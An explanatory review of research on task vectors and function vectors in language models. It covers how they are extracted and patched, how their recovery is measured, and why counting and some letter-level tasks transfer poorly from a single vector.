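# Why a single task vector fails on some algorithmic and rule-based in-context tasks

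## What is a task vector, and how is its success measured?

In-context learning is a language model's ability to perform a task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. Given the prompt "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", a capable model continues with "Yellow" without being told that the task is to name a colour. The two worked examples are the demonstrations, and the new input, "Corn", is the query. Few-shot accuracy is the share of queries a model gets right with demonstrations in the prompt, and zero-shot accuracy is the share it gets right without them, when the prompt is just "Corn →".

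In 2023, researchers found that a language model often condenses the task demonstrated in its prompt into a single vector. Copying that vector into a prompt without demonstrations restores most of the accuracy that the demonstrations provided. This works for naming capitals, forming plurals, and some tasks that look algorithmic, such as giving the next letter of the alphabet. It works much less well for counting, rules that can be identified only from several examples together, two-way mappings (such as switching each letter to the opposite case), and answers with several parts. There are several possible explanations for these failures, and judging between them depends on exactly how researchers make and score the vector.

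### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A model splits its text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or symbols such as the arrow. It turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and updates these vectors through a series of layers. The vector for one token at one layer is called a hidden state. LLaMA 7B, one of the models in the early experiments, has 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers each. The last token's hidden state at the final layer determines the probabilities for the next token, and therefore the answer.

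Attention, a step in every layer, lets one token's state take in information from the states of others. In these models attention is causal, so a token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it. The first arrow in the fruit prompt comes before "Red", so its state cannot reflect the colour the user has in mind. The last arrow comes after both demonstrations and the query, and the model has to produce its answer from there. Anything the demonstrations contribute to the first token of the answer must therefore reach that arrow by the top layer. It is less clear whether that information ever forms one compact description of the task there, at a single layer, that would work equally well for any other query.

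### Extracting and patching the vector

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, tested this with a procedure that most later work has kept:

1. Run the model on the demonstrations followed by a dummy query, for example "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Plum →".
2. Save the hidden state of the last arrow after layer L, somewhere in the middle of the stack. This saved state is the task vector, written θ.
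3. Run the model again on the real query alone, "Corn →". When this run reaches layer L, overwrite the arrow's hidden state with θ. Replacing a state in one run with a state saved from another is known as patching.
4. Let the remaining layers run as usual and read off the answer.

The arrow in the second run is only a placeholder, since patching overwrites its state. Patching doesn't change the hidden states of "Corn", so the layers above L can still read them through attention. If the patch works, those layers combine "name the colour" from θ with "corn" from the query.

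The dummy query keeps the saved state from carrying the answer to the real query. If the experimenter had saved the last arrow's state from a prompt that ended in "Corn →", the first L layers could already have attended to Corn and computed "Yellow", and patching in that state would then have transferred an answer instead of a task. The Plum prompt doesn't contain Corn, so any answer in its saved state would be the colour of a plum, and the patched run would get corn wrong. Hendel and colleagues also tried blocking attention to the query while the vector formed, but that led to poor performance.

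The bare prompt in step 3 prevents the opposite problem. If the prompt still included the demonstrations, the layers above L could attend to them directly, and a correct answer would be little evidence about θ. With the bare prompt, those layers can get information about the demonstrations only from θ.

That leaves the choice of L. Hendel and colleagues tried different layers on a development set, a batch of queries reserved for such choices, and took the layer that gave the highest accuracy. Accuracy peaked at a similar intermediate layer in all their models, in spite of differences in size and depth. Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, followed the same recipe on newer models, Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3. For each model and task they built prompts with eight demonstrations, used 50 queries to find the best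 layer, and scored the vector on the rest. A separate search for every task matters when the subject is failure, because it removes the excuse that a layer picked to suit translation was simply wrong for counting. (The search was coarse, though: every third layer in the smaller Gemma models and every sixth in the largest.)

### The hypothesis behind the procedure

Hendel and colleagues put their claim as an equation:

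T([S, x]) = f(x; A(S))

Here T is the whole model, S the demonstrations and x the query. The left side is an ordinary few-shot run, and the right side splits that run into two steps. The learning algorithm, A, computes θ from the demonstrations without using the query. The rule application, f, then answers the query from θ without going back to the demonstrations. In the procedure above, the first L layers carry out A and the later layers carry out f. θ picks out one function from a family, as a slope and intercept pick out one straight line. A transformer, the architecture behind these models, does not automatically keep to either half of this split, because attention gives every layer access to both S and x.

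If the equation holds, the patched run should do about as well as the few-shot run. A match shows that θ is enough to produce the answers, but not that an ordinary few-shot run depends on it. Hendel and colleagues tested that separately by patching in the vector of a conflicting task. A mismatch is harder to interpret, because accuracy alone can't distinguish between several possible explanations: θ may not have contained the whole rule, it may have contained the rule in a form that the layers above L could not use in a bare prompt, or those layers may normally use the demonstrations a second time.

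In 2023, Hendel and colleagues tested task vectors on 18 algorithmic, translation, linguistic and factual tasks, using seven open models with between 2.8 and 30 billion parameters. Averaged over the tasks, runs patched with a vector kept around 80 to 90% of few-shot accuracy, while the bare prompt without a vector reached only 10 to 20%. Other results suggested that the vectors described the tasks. The researchers made 50 vectors per task in LLaMA 7B, changing the demonstrations and the dummy query each time, and found that vectors for the same task lay closer together than vectors for different tasks. Projecting the French-to-English vector of LLaMA 13B onto the model's vocabulary gave many irrelevant tokens, but also "English" and "translate", neither of which had appeared in the prompt.

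Every answer in these 18 tasks was a single token, and every rule was simple enough to state in a line. Hendel and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations section that they studied cases where one task vector suffices, and that "more complex ICL cases may require more elaborate parameterization" (ICL is in-context learning). An average over 18 tasks can also hide poor performance on one of them.

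### Function vectors

In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2024) used a different method to build a related object, the function vector. Each attention layer has several parallel units called heads, which move different kinds of information between tokens. GPT-J, their smallest model, has 28 layers with 16 heads each. They first recorded every head's average output at the last token over many correct prompts for a task. Then they shuffled the answers in the demonstrations, so that the prompt no longer showed the task, and replaced one head's output with its recorded average. They measured that head's contribution by how much the probability of the correct answer rose. They averaged this rise over tasks, ranked the heads, and kept the top ten for GPT-J and up to a hundred for larger models. They used the same heads for every task and defined a task's function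 vector as the sum of those heads' average outputs on that task.

Todd and colleagues also insert the vector differently. They add the function vector to the last token's hidden state, about a third of the way through the model's layers, whereas Hendel and colleagues overwrite the state. Unlike addition, overwriting destroys whatever the model has already computed at that position. This could matter for a task that builds up intermediate results there, and Li and colleagues mention it as one possible reason for failed transfers.

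On six tasks, adding the function vector raised GPT-J's zero-shot accuracy from 5.5% to 57.5%, and Llama 2 70B's from 8.2% to 83.8%. Adding the plain average of the last token's hidden states raised GPT-J's only to 9.5%, so the choice of heads matters. Todd and colleagues counted only queries that the model answers correctly with ten demonstrations. Few-shot accuracy is therefore 100% by construction, and the score with the vector added is a share of few-shot performance. Comparing the 57.5% with Hendel and colleagues' 80 to 90% still doesn't show which vector is better, because the tasks, the averaging and the rule for picking a layer all differ.

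Methods have since become less strict. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) computes a separate function vector for each prompt, multiplies it by a scaling factor before adding it, and reports the best accuracy over a sweep of layers and factors.

### The recovery ratio and its traps

Accuracy is the usual measure of success for all these vectors. In *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Kwon, Choi and Sohn (2026) argue that accuracy gives little insight into why one vector beats another. They propose measuring how far the model's distribution over possible answers, when it uses the vector, is from its few-shot distribution. On four text-classification benchmarks, a smaller distance went with higher accuracy, and most correlations were above 0.6 in absolute value, so accuracy is a reasonable summary, at least for classification.

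Raw accuracy does not travel well between tasks, though, because some are harder than others even with demonstrations. Li and colleagues therefore divide:

recovery ratio = zero-shot accuracy with the vector inserted / few-shot accuracy

For the country-to-capital task in GPT-J, Hendel and colleagues report a few-shot accuracy of 0.80 and a patched accuracy of 0.72, so the recovery ratio is 0.72 / 0.80 = 0.90, or 90%. Using a ratio also offsets some of the effect of strict scoring. Li and colleagues accept only answers that match the reference word exactly, which can miss correct answers on antonym and translation tasks, where several words may be right. This lowers both the few-shot and patched accuracies, so some of the effect cancels when one is divided by the other.

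The ratio compares performance with the vector only to few-shot performance, so it includes whatever the model could do without the vector. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) requires a successful vector to bring performance close to the few-shot level and above the zero-shot level.

Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, provide a clean case. Their model scored 40.0% on factual relations without useful demonstrations and 66.0% with them. They then patched 4,023 of the hidden state's 4,096 dimensions, leaving out the few directions that carried the task, and accuracy stayed at exactly 40.0%. The patch had achieved nothing, yet the plain ratio would come to 40.0 / 66.0, or 61%. Tang and colleagues avoid this by measuring how much of the gap the patch closes:

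baseline-subtracted recovery = (patched accuracy − baseline) / (few-shot accuracy − baseline)

This measure gives 0% for the useless patch. For GPT-J on the capitals task, where zero-shot accuracy was 0.19, it gives (0.72 − 0.19) / (0.80 − 0.19), or 87%, close to the 90% from the plain ratio. The two measures differ much only when the baseline is high.

A high baseline can also come from guessing. In *Label Words as Local Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2024) gave LLaMA 7B tasks with only two possible answers, such as replying 1 to a string of more than five letters and 0 to a shorter one. Random guessing would score 50% on these tasks. The table lists two of them alongside three results from Hendel and colleagues. The baseline is the guessing rate for the Zheng and Ma tasks and zero-shot accuracy for the Hendel results.

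| Task and model | Baseline | Patched | Few-shot | Recovery ratio | Baseline-subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First item of a list, LLaMA 30B (Hendel and colleagues) | 0.96 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 98% | 50% |
| Previous letter, Pythia 6.9B (Hendel and colleagues) | 0.01 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 93% | 93% |
| Previous letter, LLaMA 30B (Hendel and colleagues) | 0.02 | 0.56 | 0.80 | 70% | 69% |
| String longer than five letters, LLaMA 7B (Zheng and colleagues) | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 75% | 18% |
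| Second number at least as large as the first, eight demonstrations, LLaMA 7B (Zheng and colleagues) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 88% | 0% |

The most extreme case is the last row, where the patched model did no better than a coin flip but the plain ratio is still 88%. This is partly because guessing raises the numerator and partly because the unpatched model had barely learned the task from its demonstrations.

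On two-answer tasks, subtracting zero-shot accuracy may not be enough to isolate how much of the rule a vector carries. A bare string of letters doesn't indicate that the answer should be 0 or 1, so the model's zero-shot accuracy could be close to zero. A vector that conveyed only the format, "answer 0 or 1", would then raise accuracy to about 50% without carrying any of the rule. The safer baseline is the higher of zero-shot accuracy and the guessing rate.

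Subtraction also has a weakness, which the first row shows. LLaMA 30B picked the first item of a list 96% of the time with no demonstrations, leaving a gap of only four points. If patched accuracy had been 0.96 instead of 0.98, recovery would have been 0% instead of 50%; at 1.00, it would have been 100%. *Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?* (2026), which credits the formula to Meng and colleagues (2022), also describes how tiny changes in score produce enormous percentages when the denominator is near zero, and how values can fall outside the range from 0 to 100%. The first row is best read as showing that the task leaves almost nothing for a vector to restore.

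Subtraction also doesn't help when few-shot accuracy is low because the model lacks the skill, as the two previous-letter rows show. Pythia's vector recovers 93% by either measure and LLaMA's about 70%, but LLaMA with its vector answers twice as many queries correctly. Pythia could hardly do the task from demonstrations, so its vector needed only a few correct answers for a high recovery figure. Leaving out tasks the model cannot do is a partial safeguard. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues, 2025) follows Todd and colleagues in selecting heads only on datasets where the model beats chance. Because recovery figures can mislead with or without subtraction, a claim that a vector works or fails on a task should be reported with the baseline, patched and few-shot accuracies.

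## Which single-answer tasks does one vector restore, and which does it not?

When the answer is a single word, letter or number, one vector restores most of the tasks that researchers have tried, including many that look algorithmic. Counting is the clearest exception. Reversing the letters of a word is probably another, although few models can do it well even with demonstrations. Several other failures occur only in some models or with some wordings of the prompt, so they are weaker evidence about the task itself.

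### Letters and short lists

Six of the 18 tasks that Hendel and colleagues tested are algorithmic. Two ask for the first or last letter in a list, two ask for the next or previous letter of the alphabet, and two change a letter's case, one to uppercase and one to lowercase. The table gives the accuracies for LLaMA 13B, and its last column gives the lowest and highest patched accuracy among all seven models.

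| Task | Zero-shot | Patched | Few-shot | Patched, seven models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First item of a list | 0.77 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.74–1.00 |
| Last item of a list | 0.07 | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.60–1.00 |
| Next letter | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.66–1.00 |
| Previous letter | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.22–0.56 |
| To lower case | 0.00 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.46–1.00 |
| To upper case | 0.00 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.60–1.00 |

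On the next-letter task, the patched run did better than the few-shot run in five of the seven models. The difference is small in LLaMA 13B, where the patched run scored 1.00 and the few-shot run 0.94. Almost all the patched and few-shot scores are multiples of 0.02, which suggests about 50 queries per task, so this may be a difference of three queries. In Pythia 12B the scores were 0.96 and 0.76, so few-shot accuracy is evidently not a ceiling for the patched run. On this task, the demonstrations may sometimes bias the answer towards a letter already in the prompt, and the upper layers of a patched run have no demonstrations to attend to.

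The two letter-case tasks are a cleaner test, because every model scored 0.04 or less without demonstrations and 1.00 with them. Pythia 2.8B, the smallest model, also scored 1.00 on both tasks with the vector. GPT-J scored 0.94 converting to upper case but only 0.46 converting to lower case, and LLaMA 7B scored 0.60 and 0.74. Pythia's scores show that neither rule is too complicated for a single vector, so the lower scores in the other two models have some other cause.

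The models split in a similar way on picking the last item. LLaMA 7B, Pythia 2.8B and Pythia 12B scored at least 0.98 with the vector, and the other four scored between 0.60 and 0.70, although all seven reached at least 0.92 from demonstrations. Scores did not rise with model size, since LLaMA 13B and 30B were both well behind LLaMA 7B.

The previous-letter task has the lowest patched scores, but much of the shortfall arises because the models do poorly even with demonstrations, where only LLaMA 30B scored above 0.53. Pythia 2.8B is the only model whose vector recovered less than half of its few-shot accuracy (0.22 against 0.48). Models may do worse on this task than on the next-letter task because text usually runs through the alphabet forwards, so they see far more examples of that order in training.

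A single vector sometimes restored less of the few-shot accuracy on non-algorithmic tasks than on algorithmic ones. In Pythia 2.8B, the English-to-Spanish vector reached an accuracy of 0.26, compared with 0.76 for few-shot prompting. This recovery ratio of 34% is lower than the ratio for any of the six algorithmic tasks in any of the seven models.

### Counting among three words

In September 2025, Li and colleagues published a larger test of how vectors improve as the prompt grows. They used 14 tasks with short answers on the 4, 12 and 27 billion parameter versions of Gemma 3. Four tasks draw on vocabulary or facts: antonyms, capitals, English to French, and the company behind a product. The other ten are more algorithmic:

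- choosing the first, middle or last of five words
- choosing the colour, or the fruit, from a list that also holds two animals
- giving the position of the colour, or of the fruit, in a list of three
- counting the colours, or the fruits, in a list of three
- giving the number of letters in a word

Most tasks had 512 queries with answers. The researchers kept each task's chosen layer fixed while they extracted vectors from prompts with 0, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 demonstrations. For each number of demonstrations, they compared patched accuracy with few-shot accuracy. On some tasks they also let the layer vary with the number of demonstrations, and the results were very similar.

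On 12 of the 14 tasks, vectors from longer prompts worked better, and the recovery ratio stayed fairly stable as few-shot accuracy rose. A single hidden state can therefore combine evidence from many demonstrations. The exceptions were the two tasks that involve counting the colours or fruits in a list, such as two colours in "snake, gold, indigo" and one fruit in "lime, newt, bunny". The models counted substantially better with more demonstrations in the prompt, but the vectors' accuracy lagged behind. Even with 32 demonstrations, the vectors recovered less than half of few-shot accuracy at all three model sizes.

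Several of the tasks that did transfer resemble counting, which helps to narrow down why counting did not. Choosing the colour from a list with two animals requires the model to tell colours from animals, so a vector can evidently direct it to a category of words. The position task uses the same sort of list, and its answer is a kind of number ("monkey, oryx, white" gives "third"). Recognising colours and answering with numbers are therefore unlikely to be the whole problem. The model can give the position once it has found the one colour, but a count depends on all three words and has to go up with each match. Giving a word's length ("negotiate" gives 9) may not require counting, since a model could have learned how long common words are, much as it has learned what they mean.

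Li and colleagues suggest that counting may need more state tracking, which means keeping and updating an intermediate value such as the count so far. They say the model may never condense the counting steps into the hidden state before the answer, or the hidden state may contain what is needed but fail to restart those steps when copied into a bare prompt.

The task can at least be identified from the hidden state. Li and colleagues trained linear classifiers to tell the tasks apart using the hidden states of tokens that every prompt shares, such as "Q" and the colons. In the 27 billion parameter model, classifiers trained on the other shared tokens identified every single-answer task, including both counting tasks, from the hidden state of the final colon, which is where the task vector comes from. This makes it unlikely that counting fails because the vectors for different tasks look alike.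 It doesn't show that the vector contains a method for counting, because a classifier might need only a trace of the demonstrated answers ("two" in one task, "third" in another).

Guessing can raise the recovery ratio, so it casts more doubt on the successes than on the failures. If "one", "two" and "three" occur equally often, guessing among them is right about a third of the time. When few-shot accuracy is 0.90, the 50% line is at 0.45, not far above that. The counting vectors stayed below the line even with this help. The position task also has three possible answers, and guessing could put a poor vector above the line if few-shot accuracy were lower. With few-shot accuracy of 0.60, a patched accuracy of 0.33 gives a recovery ratio of 55%.

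The definition of failure is also narrow. A task counts as hard to transfer only if its vector recovers less than half of few-shot accuracy at all three model sizes, so a task that fell short at two of them would not be on the list. Li and colleagues present accuracy by task in bar charts without printed values, so it would be too strong to say that the other 12 tasks, which avoided this failure, were all fully restored.

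### The same tasks in Qwen3

Li and colleagues repeated the experiment on Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. Counting colours and counting fruits failed again at every size, and so did two more tasks, translating from English to French and choosing the first of five words.

Difficulty is a poor explanation for the two extra failures in Qwen3, French translation and choosing the first word of a list. Choosing the first word must be among the easiest tasks in the set, and choosing the middle or last word, which looks no easier, did not fail in Qwen3 by the same definition. French translation and first-word choice also did not fail in Gemma 3. Strict scoring of French translations can't explain this difference, because the researchers scored both families of models in the same way. Something about Qwen3, or about how the procedure suits it, is a more likely cause. The counting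 failures are more likely to come from the task itself, because counting is the only kind of task that failed in all six models.

Li and colleagues also tried function vectors, which are added to the hidden state instead of overwriting it. They chose the attention heads separately for each task, but tasks that need state tracking remained hard in Qwen3. In Gemma 3, function vectors restored no task, including the ones that ordinary task vectors restored easily, so their failure doesn't show that the model lacks transferable task representations. The researchers suspect that Gemma's hidden states grow so large in later layers that the added vector needs scaling up.

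### Changing letters and stepping through sequences

Todd and colleagues tested function vectors on more than 40 tasks, some of which change the letters of a word. Capitalising a word was one of the more successful tasks: in GPT-J, its vector restored the correct answer to 70.5% of the queries that the model could answer from demonstrations. Among the six main tasks, only capital cities did better, at 83.2%. Antonyms reached 48.2%, plurals 47.0%, French translations 44.7% and past tenses 19.7%.

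The low score on past tense, an ordinary grammatical task, depended partly on the prompt that received the vector. When the researchers added the same vector to the end of a sentence beginning *The word "x", means*, GPT-J gave the past tense 49.3% of the time, and with another sentence it did so 67.2% of the time. The scoring was looser, because the right word could appear anywhere in the first five tokens, but without the vector the model never gave the past tense in the first sentence. The vector therefore contained more information about the task than the bare prompt revealed. Capitalising reached 94.3% in the first sentence.

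One exception was changing a capital to lower case, where Todd and colleagues report that the vector had little effect in GPT-J. The same was true of synonyms, sentiment and naming an athlete's sport. In the same model, Hendel and colleagues' vector scored 0.94 on converting to upper case but 0.46 on converting to lower case. Two different methods thus found the same imbalance in GPT-J, with one study using single letters and the other whole words. The three Pythia models did well on lower case, so the imbalance seems specific to GPT-J.

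Adding a second step did not make letter tasks fail either. Todd and colleagues gave the model a list of words and asked for a changed version of the last one. They scored all queries here, including those that the model got wrong from demonstrations:

| Change to the last word | GPT-J, vector | GPT-J, few-shot | Llama 2 70B, vector | Llama 2 70B, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalise | 0.64 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
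| Past tense | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Plural | 0.28 | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.98 |
| Translate into French | 0.16 | 0.45 | 0.13 | 0.84 |

The past-tense results show why one model isn't enough to judge a task. GPT-J's vector recovered about a fifth of few-shot accuracy, while Llama 2 70B's recovered nearly all of it. On the French task, Llama 2 70B was much better than GPT-J when given demonstrations, but its vector did no better than GPT-J's.

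Todd and colleagues also tested tasks where the answer is the next or previous item in a sequence, including days, months, letters and numbers. Function vectors raised accuracy well above the zero-shot level in GPT-J and in all three sizes of Llama 2. With the forward vector, GPT-J answered "a" when given "z" and "January" when given "December". With the backward vector, it answered "Saturday" when given "Sunday". Without a vector, it usually repeated the query in such cases.

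Todd and colleagues conclude from these wrap-around answers that the vector triggers a computation in the later layers. If it only shifted each word's representation by a fixed amount, seven shifts would have to lead from Monday back to Monday, which is possible only if the shift is zero. The vector does not need to contain the order of the days, because the model already encodes it. On this account, an algorithmic task can transfer well as long as the model has a procedure that the vector can trigger. Counting remains unexplained, because Gemma 3 can improve at it from demonstrations and so has some procedure for it that the vector does not trigger.

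Llama 2 13B did no better than chance at capitalising the second letter of a word, even with demonstrations, and both it and GPT-J were at chance when asked for the alphabetically first word in a list. Todd and colleagues therefore left these letter tasks out of the vector tests, so there is no vector result to explain.

### A prediction that character tasks would fail

Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, directly tested the idea that letter-level tasks are special by recording predictions for 12 tasks before running any model. The six models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, were the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Mistral. Nadaf expected accuracy with the vector to be at most 0.05 for putting a word in upper case, 0.08 for spelling it backwards and 0.20 for giving its first letter, and much higher for grammatical and factual tasks.

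To make each vector, Nadaf averaged the last token's hidden state over 15 prompts with five demonstrations each, then subtracted the average for the same 15 queries without demonstrations. Nadaf multiplied the result by a strength between 0.5 and 5 and added it to the last token's hidden state in a new prompt. Each task had eight wordings, each with its own vector, and the reported score is the mean over the wordings. The table gives scores for the three character tasks in the order zero-shot / with the vector / five-shot.

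| Model | Upper case | First letter | Spelled backwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 0.07 / 0.413 / 0.86 | 0.17 / 0.357 / 0.26 | 0.00 / 0.028 / 0.07 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruct | 0.23 / 0.725 / 0.94 | 0.27 / 0.777 / 0.38 | 0.05 / 0.185 / 0.47 |
| Gemma 2 9B, base | 0.06 / 0.718 / 1.00 | 0.45 / 0.613 / 0.36 | 0.04 / 0.085 / 0.28 |
| Gemma 2 9B, instruct | 0.40 / 0.865 / 1.00 | 0.41 / 0.748 / 0.15 | 0.34 / 0.393 / 0.26 |
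| Mistral 7B, base | 0.01 / 0.030 / 0.08 | 0.23 / 0.573 / 0.43 | 0.00 / 0.030 / 0.15 |
| Mistral 7B, instruct | 0.03 / 0.088 / 0.08 | 0.11 / 0.723 / 0.30 | 0.01 / 0.037 / 0.07 |

The prediction for upper case was wrong wherever the models could do the task. Baseline-subtracted recovery was between 70% and 78% in both Gemma models and the instruction-tuned Llama. The Mistral models scored only 0.08 even with demonstrations, so their low scores with the vector don't show that the transfer failed. Base Llama's recovery of 43% is an average over prompt wordings that gave very different results. Its accuracy was 0.90 when the prompt began "The uppercase version of" and zero when the prompt put the word first and continued "in uppercase is". This model's lowest scores for plurals, antonyms and capital cities also came from wordings that put the query first.

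The first-letter result looks even better, with the vector beating five demonstrations in all six models, but the scoring may inflate it. Nadaf accepted any output that contained the expected answer. That rule is reasonable for whole words, but it also marks a model correct for repeating "apple" when the answer is "a". When Nadaf converted base Llama's first-letter vector into vocabulary items, about 82% of the top ones fitted the task. Most were single characters, though not the right letters for particular queries. The vector therefore seems to push the model towards answering with a letter, but the size of its advantage over demonstrations is doubtful.

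Nadaf used the logit lens, which applies the model's own output layer to its hidden states at earlier layers. In 10 of the 72 combinations of task and model, the vector worked even though the lens did not reveal the right answer at any layer of the bare prompt. The vectors themselves produced mostly incoherent words. Nadaf takes both results as evidence that vectors contain instructions for a computation rather than answers, which fits Todd and colleagues' wrap-around results. The comparison is uneven, however, because the lens test covers only the very next token, while the accuracy score counts a right answer anywhere in the first few.

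Across the 12 tasks, accuracy with the vector was more closely related to the model's existing ability at the task than to the type of task. When the task was to name the category that something belongs to, accuracy with the vector was 0.085 in base Llama and 0.902 in base Gemma, close to their five-shot accuracies of 0.09 and 0.92. Within each model, the correlation between zero-shot accuracy and accuracy with the vector was between 0.73 and 0.87. Some of this correlation is expected, because a model that does a task well without a vector will usually still do it well with one.

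Spelling a word backwards came closest to the predicted failure. The instruction-tuned Llama and base Gemma are the most useful cases because both could do the task to some extent from demonstrations. Their vectors closed only 32% and 19% of the gap between zero-shot and five-shot accuracy, even though every prompt named its task in words, so the vector did not have to identify it, and Nadaf reported the best result over all layers and strengths. However, a reversed word is seldom a single token, so the model usually has to write it in pieces. The low scores could therefore come from the letter-level rule or from having to keep following it after the first piece.

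## Does the query have to be read with the task already in mind?

A vector could describe the counting task perfectly and still fail, because the model may need information about the task while it processes the query's words. In a few-shot run, the demonstrations come before the query, so this information is available in time. In a patched run, the model processes a query without demonstrations and receives the task vector only at the last token, at an intermediate layer. If counting depends on task-specific processing at the query's earlier tokens, the patch comes too late to trigger it.

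### Counting the colours in a list

One of Li and colleagues' counting examples is "snake, gold, indigo", with the answer "two". In a few-shot run, attention can carry information from the demonstrations into the hidden states of these three words. The lower layers could then mark "gold" and "indigo" as words that count towards the answer and leave "snake" unmarked. At the last token, the model would only have to gather the marks and turn them into a number.

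In the patched run, the three words have no demonstrations to attend to. They also come before the last token, and attention runs only backwards, so the inserted vector cannot affect them at any layer. Their states may reflect that indigo is a colour and a snake is an animal, since these are facts about the words, but not that the task concerns colours. The layers above the insertion point therefore have to find, mark and count the colours, all from the last token's position. Going from "Germany" to "Berlin" takes much less computation. The model associates Berlin with Germany whatever the task is, so the later layers need only one lookup.

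The way attention works makes counting harder than finding. An attention head's output is a weighted average of what it takes from each token:

output = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + a₃v₃, where a₁ + a₂ + a₃ = 1

Suppose an attention head reads a three-word list, attends only to the colours, and takes the same content, v, from each. With two colours the output is v/2 + v/2 = v, and with one colour it is also v, so the output doesn't show how many there were. If the words already carry marks, 1 for a colour and 0 for anything else, a head can attend equally to all three words and get (0 + 1 + 1)/3 = 2/3 for two colours and 1/3 for one. A model could still have a way to count unmarked words. For example, a head could divide its attention between the colours and some fixed token, so that the share going to the colours rises with their number. But the model would need to have learned such a method and have it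 available in the layers above the insertion point.

### What patching erases

Overwriting the last token's state also erases any information that token had already gathered from the query. This hardly matters when the task is to name a country's capital, because the later layers can attend to "Germany" again. But counting takes several steps, which the later layers have to start over.

The saved state may also carry information from the dummy query. In *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied how models count records scattered through a long passage. When they copied the answer token's final-layer state between prompts with different counts, Qwen3 8B gave the source prompt's count in 95.8% of cases and Gemma 4 E4B in 100%. A middle-layer state is less likely to hold a finished answer, but if it holds even part of the dummy list's count, the patched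 run starts with the wrong number. To test this, researchers could check whether a patched model's wrong answers tend to match the counts of the dummy lists.

If the marking takes place at the query's words, both of Li and colleagues' suggestions about counting would be partly true, because the last token's state would lack the extra steps and a patch there could not restart them. Li and colleagues also suggest that such tasks may depend on states spread over several tokens and layers. Overwriting the existing state can't be the whole explanation, because function vectors, which leave that state in place, also did poorly on counting in Qwen3.

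### Inserting the task at other tokens

A patch placed before the query would avoid the main problem, because the query's words could then attend to it. Li and colleagues tested something close to this, using prompts with "Q:" before the query and a line break and "A:" after it. They saved the states of the "Q", its colon, the line break and the "A" from few-shot prompts, and patched each one into the same token of a prompt without examples. They searched for the best layer separately for each token.

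In most tasks, accuracy was close to zero for all four tokens. Among the single-answer tasks, the exceptions in Gemma 3 were naming a product's company, picking the colour from a list and choosing the first of five words. The "Q" token also produced some correct answers in Qwen3. Li and colleagues think these partial successes probably occur because the answer sometimes begins with the same token as the query, as when the model has to pick "blue" from "blue, dolphin, swan".

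These failures are weak evidence about whether the model needs the task before it reads the query. States from the early tokens failed on simple tasks too, so they probably don't contain a usable description of any task. A better test is to take the vector that does work, from the final colon, and insert it earlier in the bare prompt. Li and colleagues also tried this, leaving out queries whose first word was the answer. In Qwen3, inserting the vector at several of the other positions partly restored performance, but the results varied widely between tasks and models. They do not single out counting when they describe these results. If counting improved when the vector came before the query but not when it came after, that would be good evidence for the query-side explanation.

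### When the question comes after the list

Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, provide the most direct evidence that models mark the items in a list when the task comes before the list. They asked Llama 3.3 70B to pick one item from a list, such as the only fruit, and put the question either before or after the list. The model got 99.32% right in both orders. They then replaced each item's hidden states with states saved from the same word in neutral text, which would remove any marks. Accuracy fell to 46.09% when the question came first, but only to 96.06% when it came last.

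In another experiment with the question before the list, they arranged the item states so that the only marked item did not fit the question. They also replaced the states of the last two tokens with those from a prompt that asked a different question about the same list. When they did this at an early or middle layer, the model consistently chose the marked item, although it fitted neither question.

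When the question comes last, the model uses another method. A small set of attention heads in the middle layers, which Sen Sharma and colleagues call filter heads, attend from the last token to the matching item. Putting the question last resembles a patched run, because in both cases the model has processed the list before it gets the task. Copying the states of the last two tokens from one such prompt to another, at a middle layer, made the model pick the item that fitted the copied question about 70% of the time. When the question came first, copying raised that item's score, but never enough for the model to pick it. The model can therefore pick one item when the task comes late, which is consistent with the success of task vectors at picking the colour from a list.

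Counting seems to work differently from picking out a single item. With the question last, Llama counted the matching items correctly in 67.38% of lists and Gemma 2 27B in 64.16%, while both picked single items with about 99% accuracy. On questions that Llama otherwise got right, disabling the filter heads cut its accuracy to 22.5% at picking but only to 89.80% at counting. Sen Sharma and colleagues suspect that counting also uses mechanisms they have not identified.

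These models can evidently count when the task comes after the list, though much less reliably than they can pick. It is unclear how much of the difference comes from the order, because the counting scores cover only questions placed after the list. A question in words is also easier to use than a task vector. It spans several tokens and enters at the bottom layer, so the model can process it in every layer.

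### How models count items internally

Shan and colleagues examined runs in which Qwen3 8B and Gemma 4 E4B answered without writing out any reasoning. In the early layers, the last token of each record came to roughly encode its place in the count. Attention heads at the answer token then gathered information from all the records at once. Disabling these heads changed the answer by an average of 54.5% of the true count in Qwen and 24.7% in Gemma, compared with 4.0% and 6.0% for randomly chosen heads. In Qwen, these heads were mainly in layers 22 to 29 of 36, so a vector inserted near the middle would still come before them. A shortage of remaining layers may therefore matter less than the lack of count information on the query's words.

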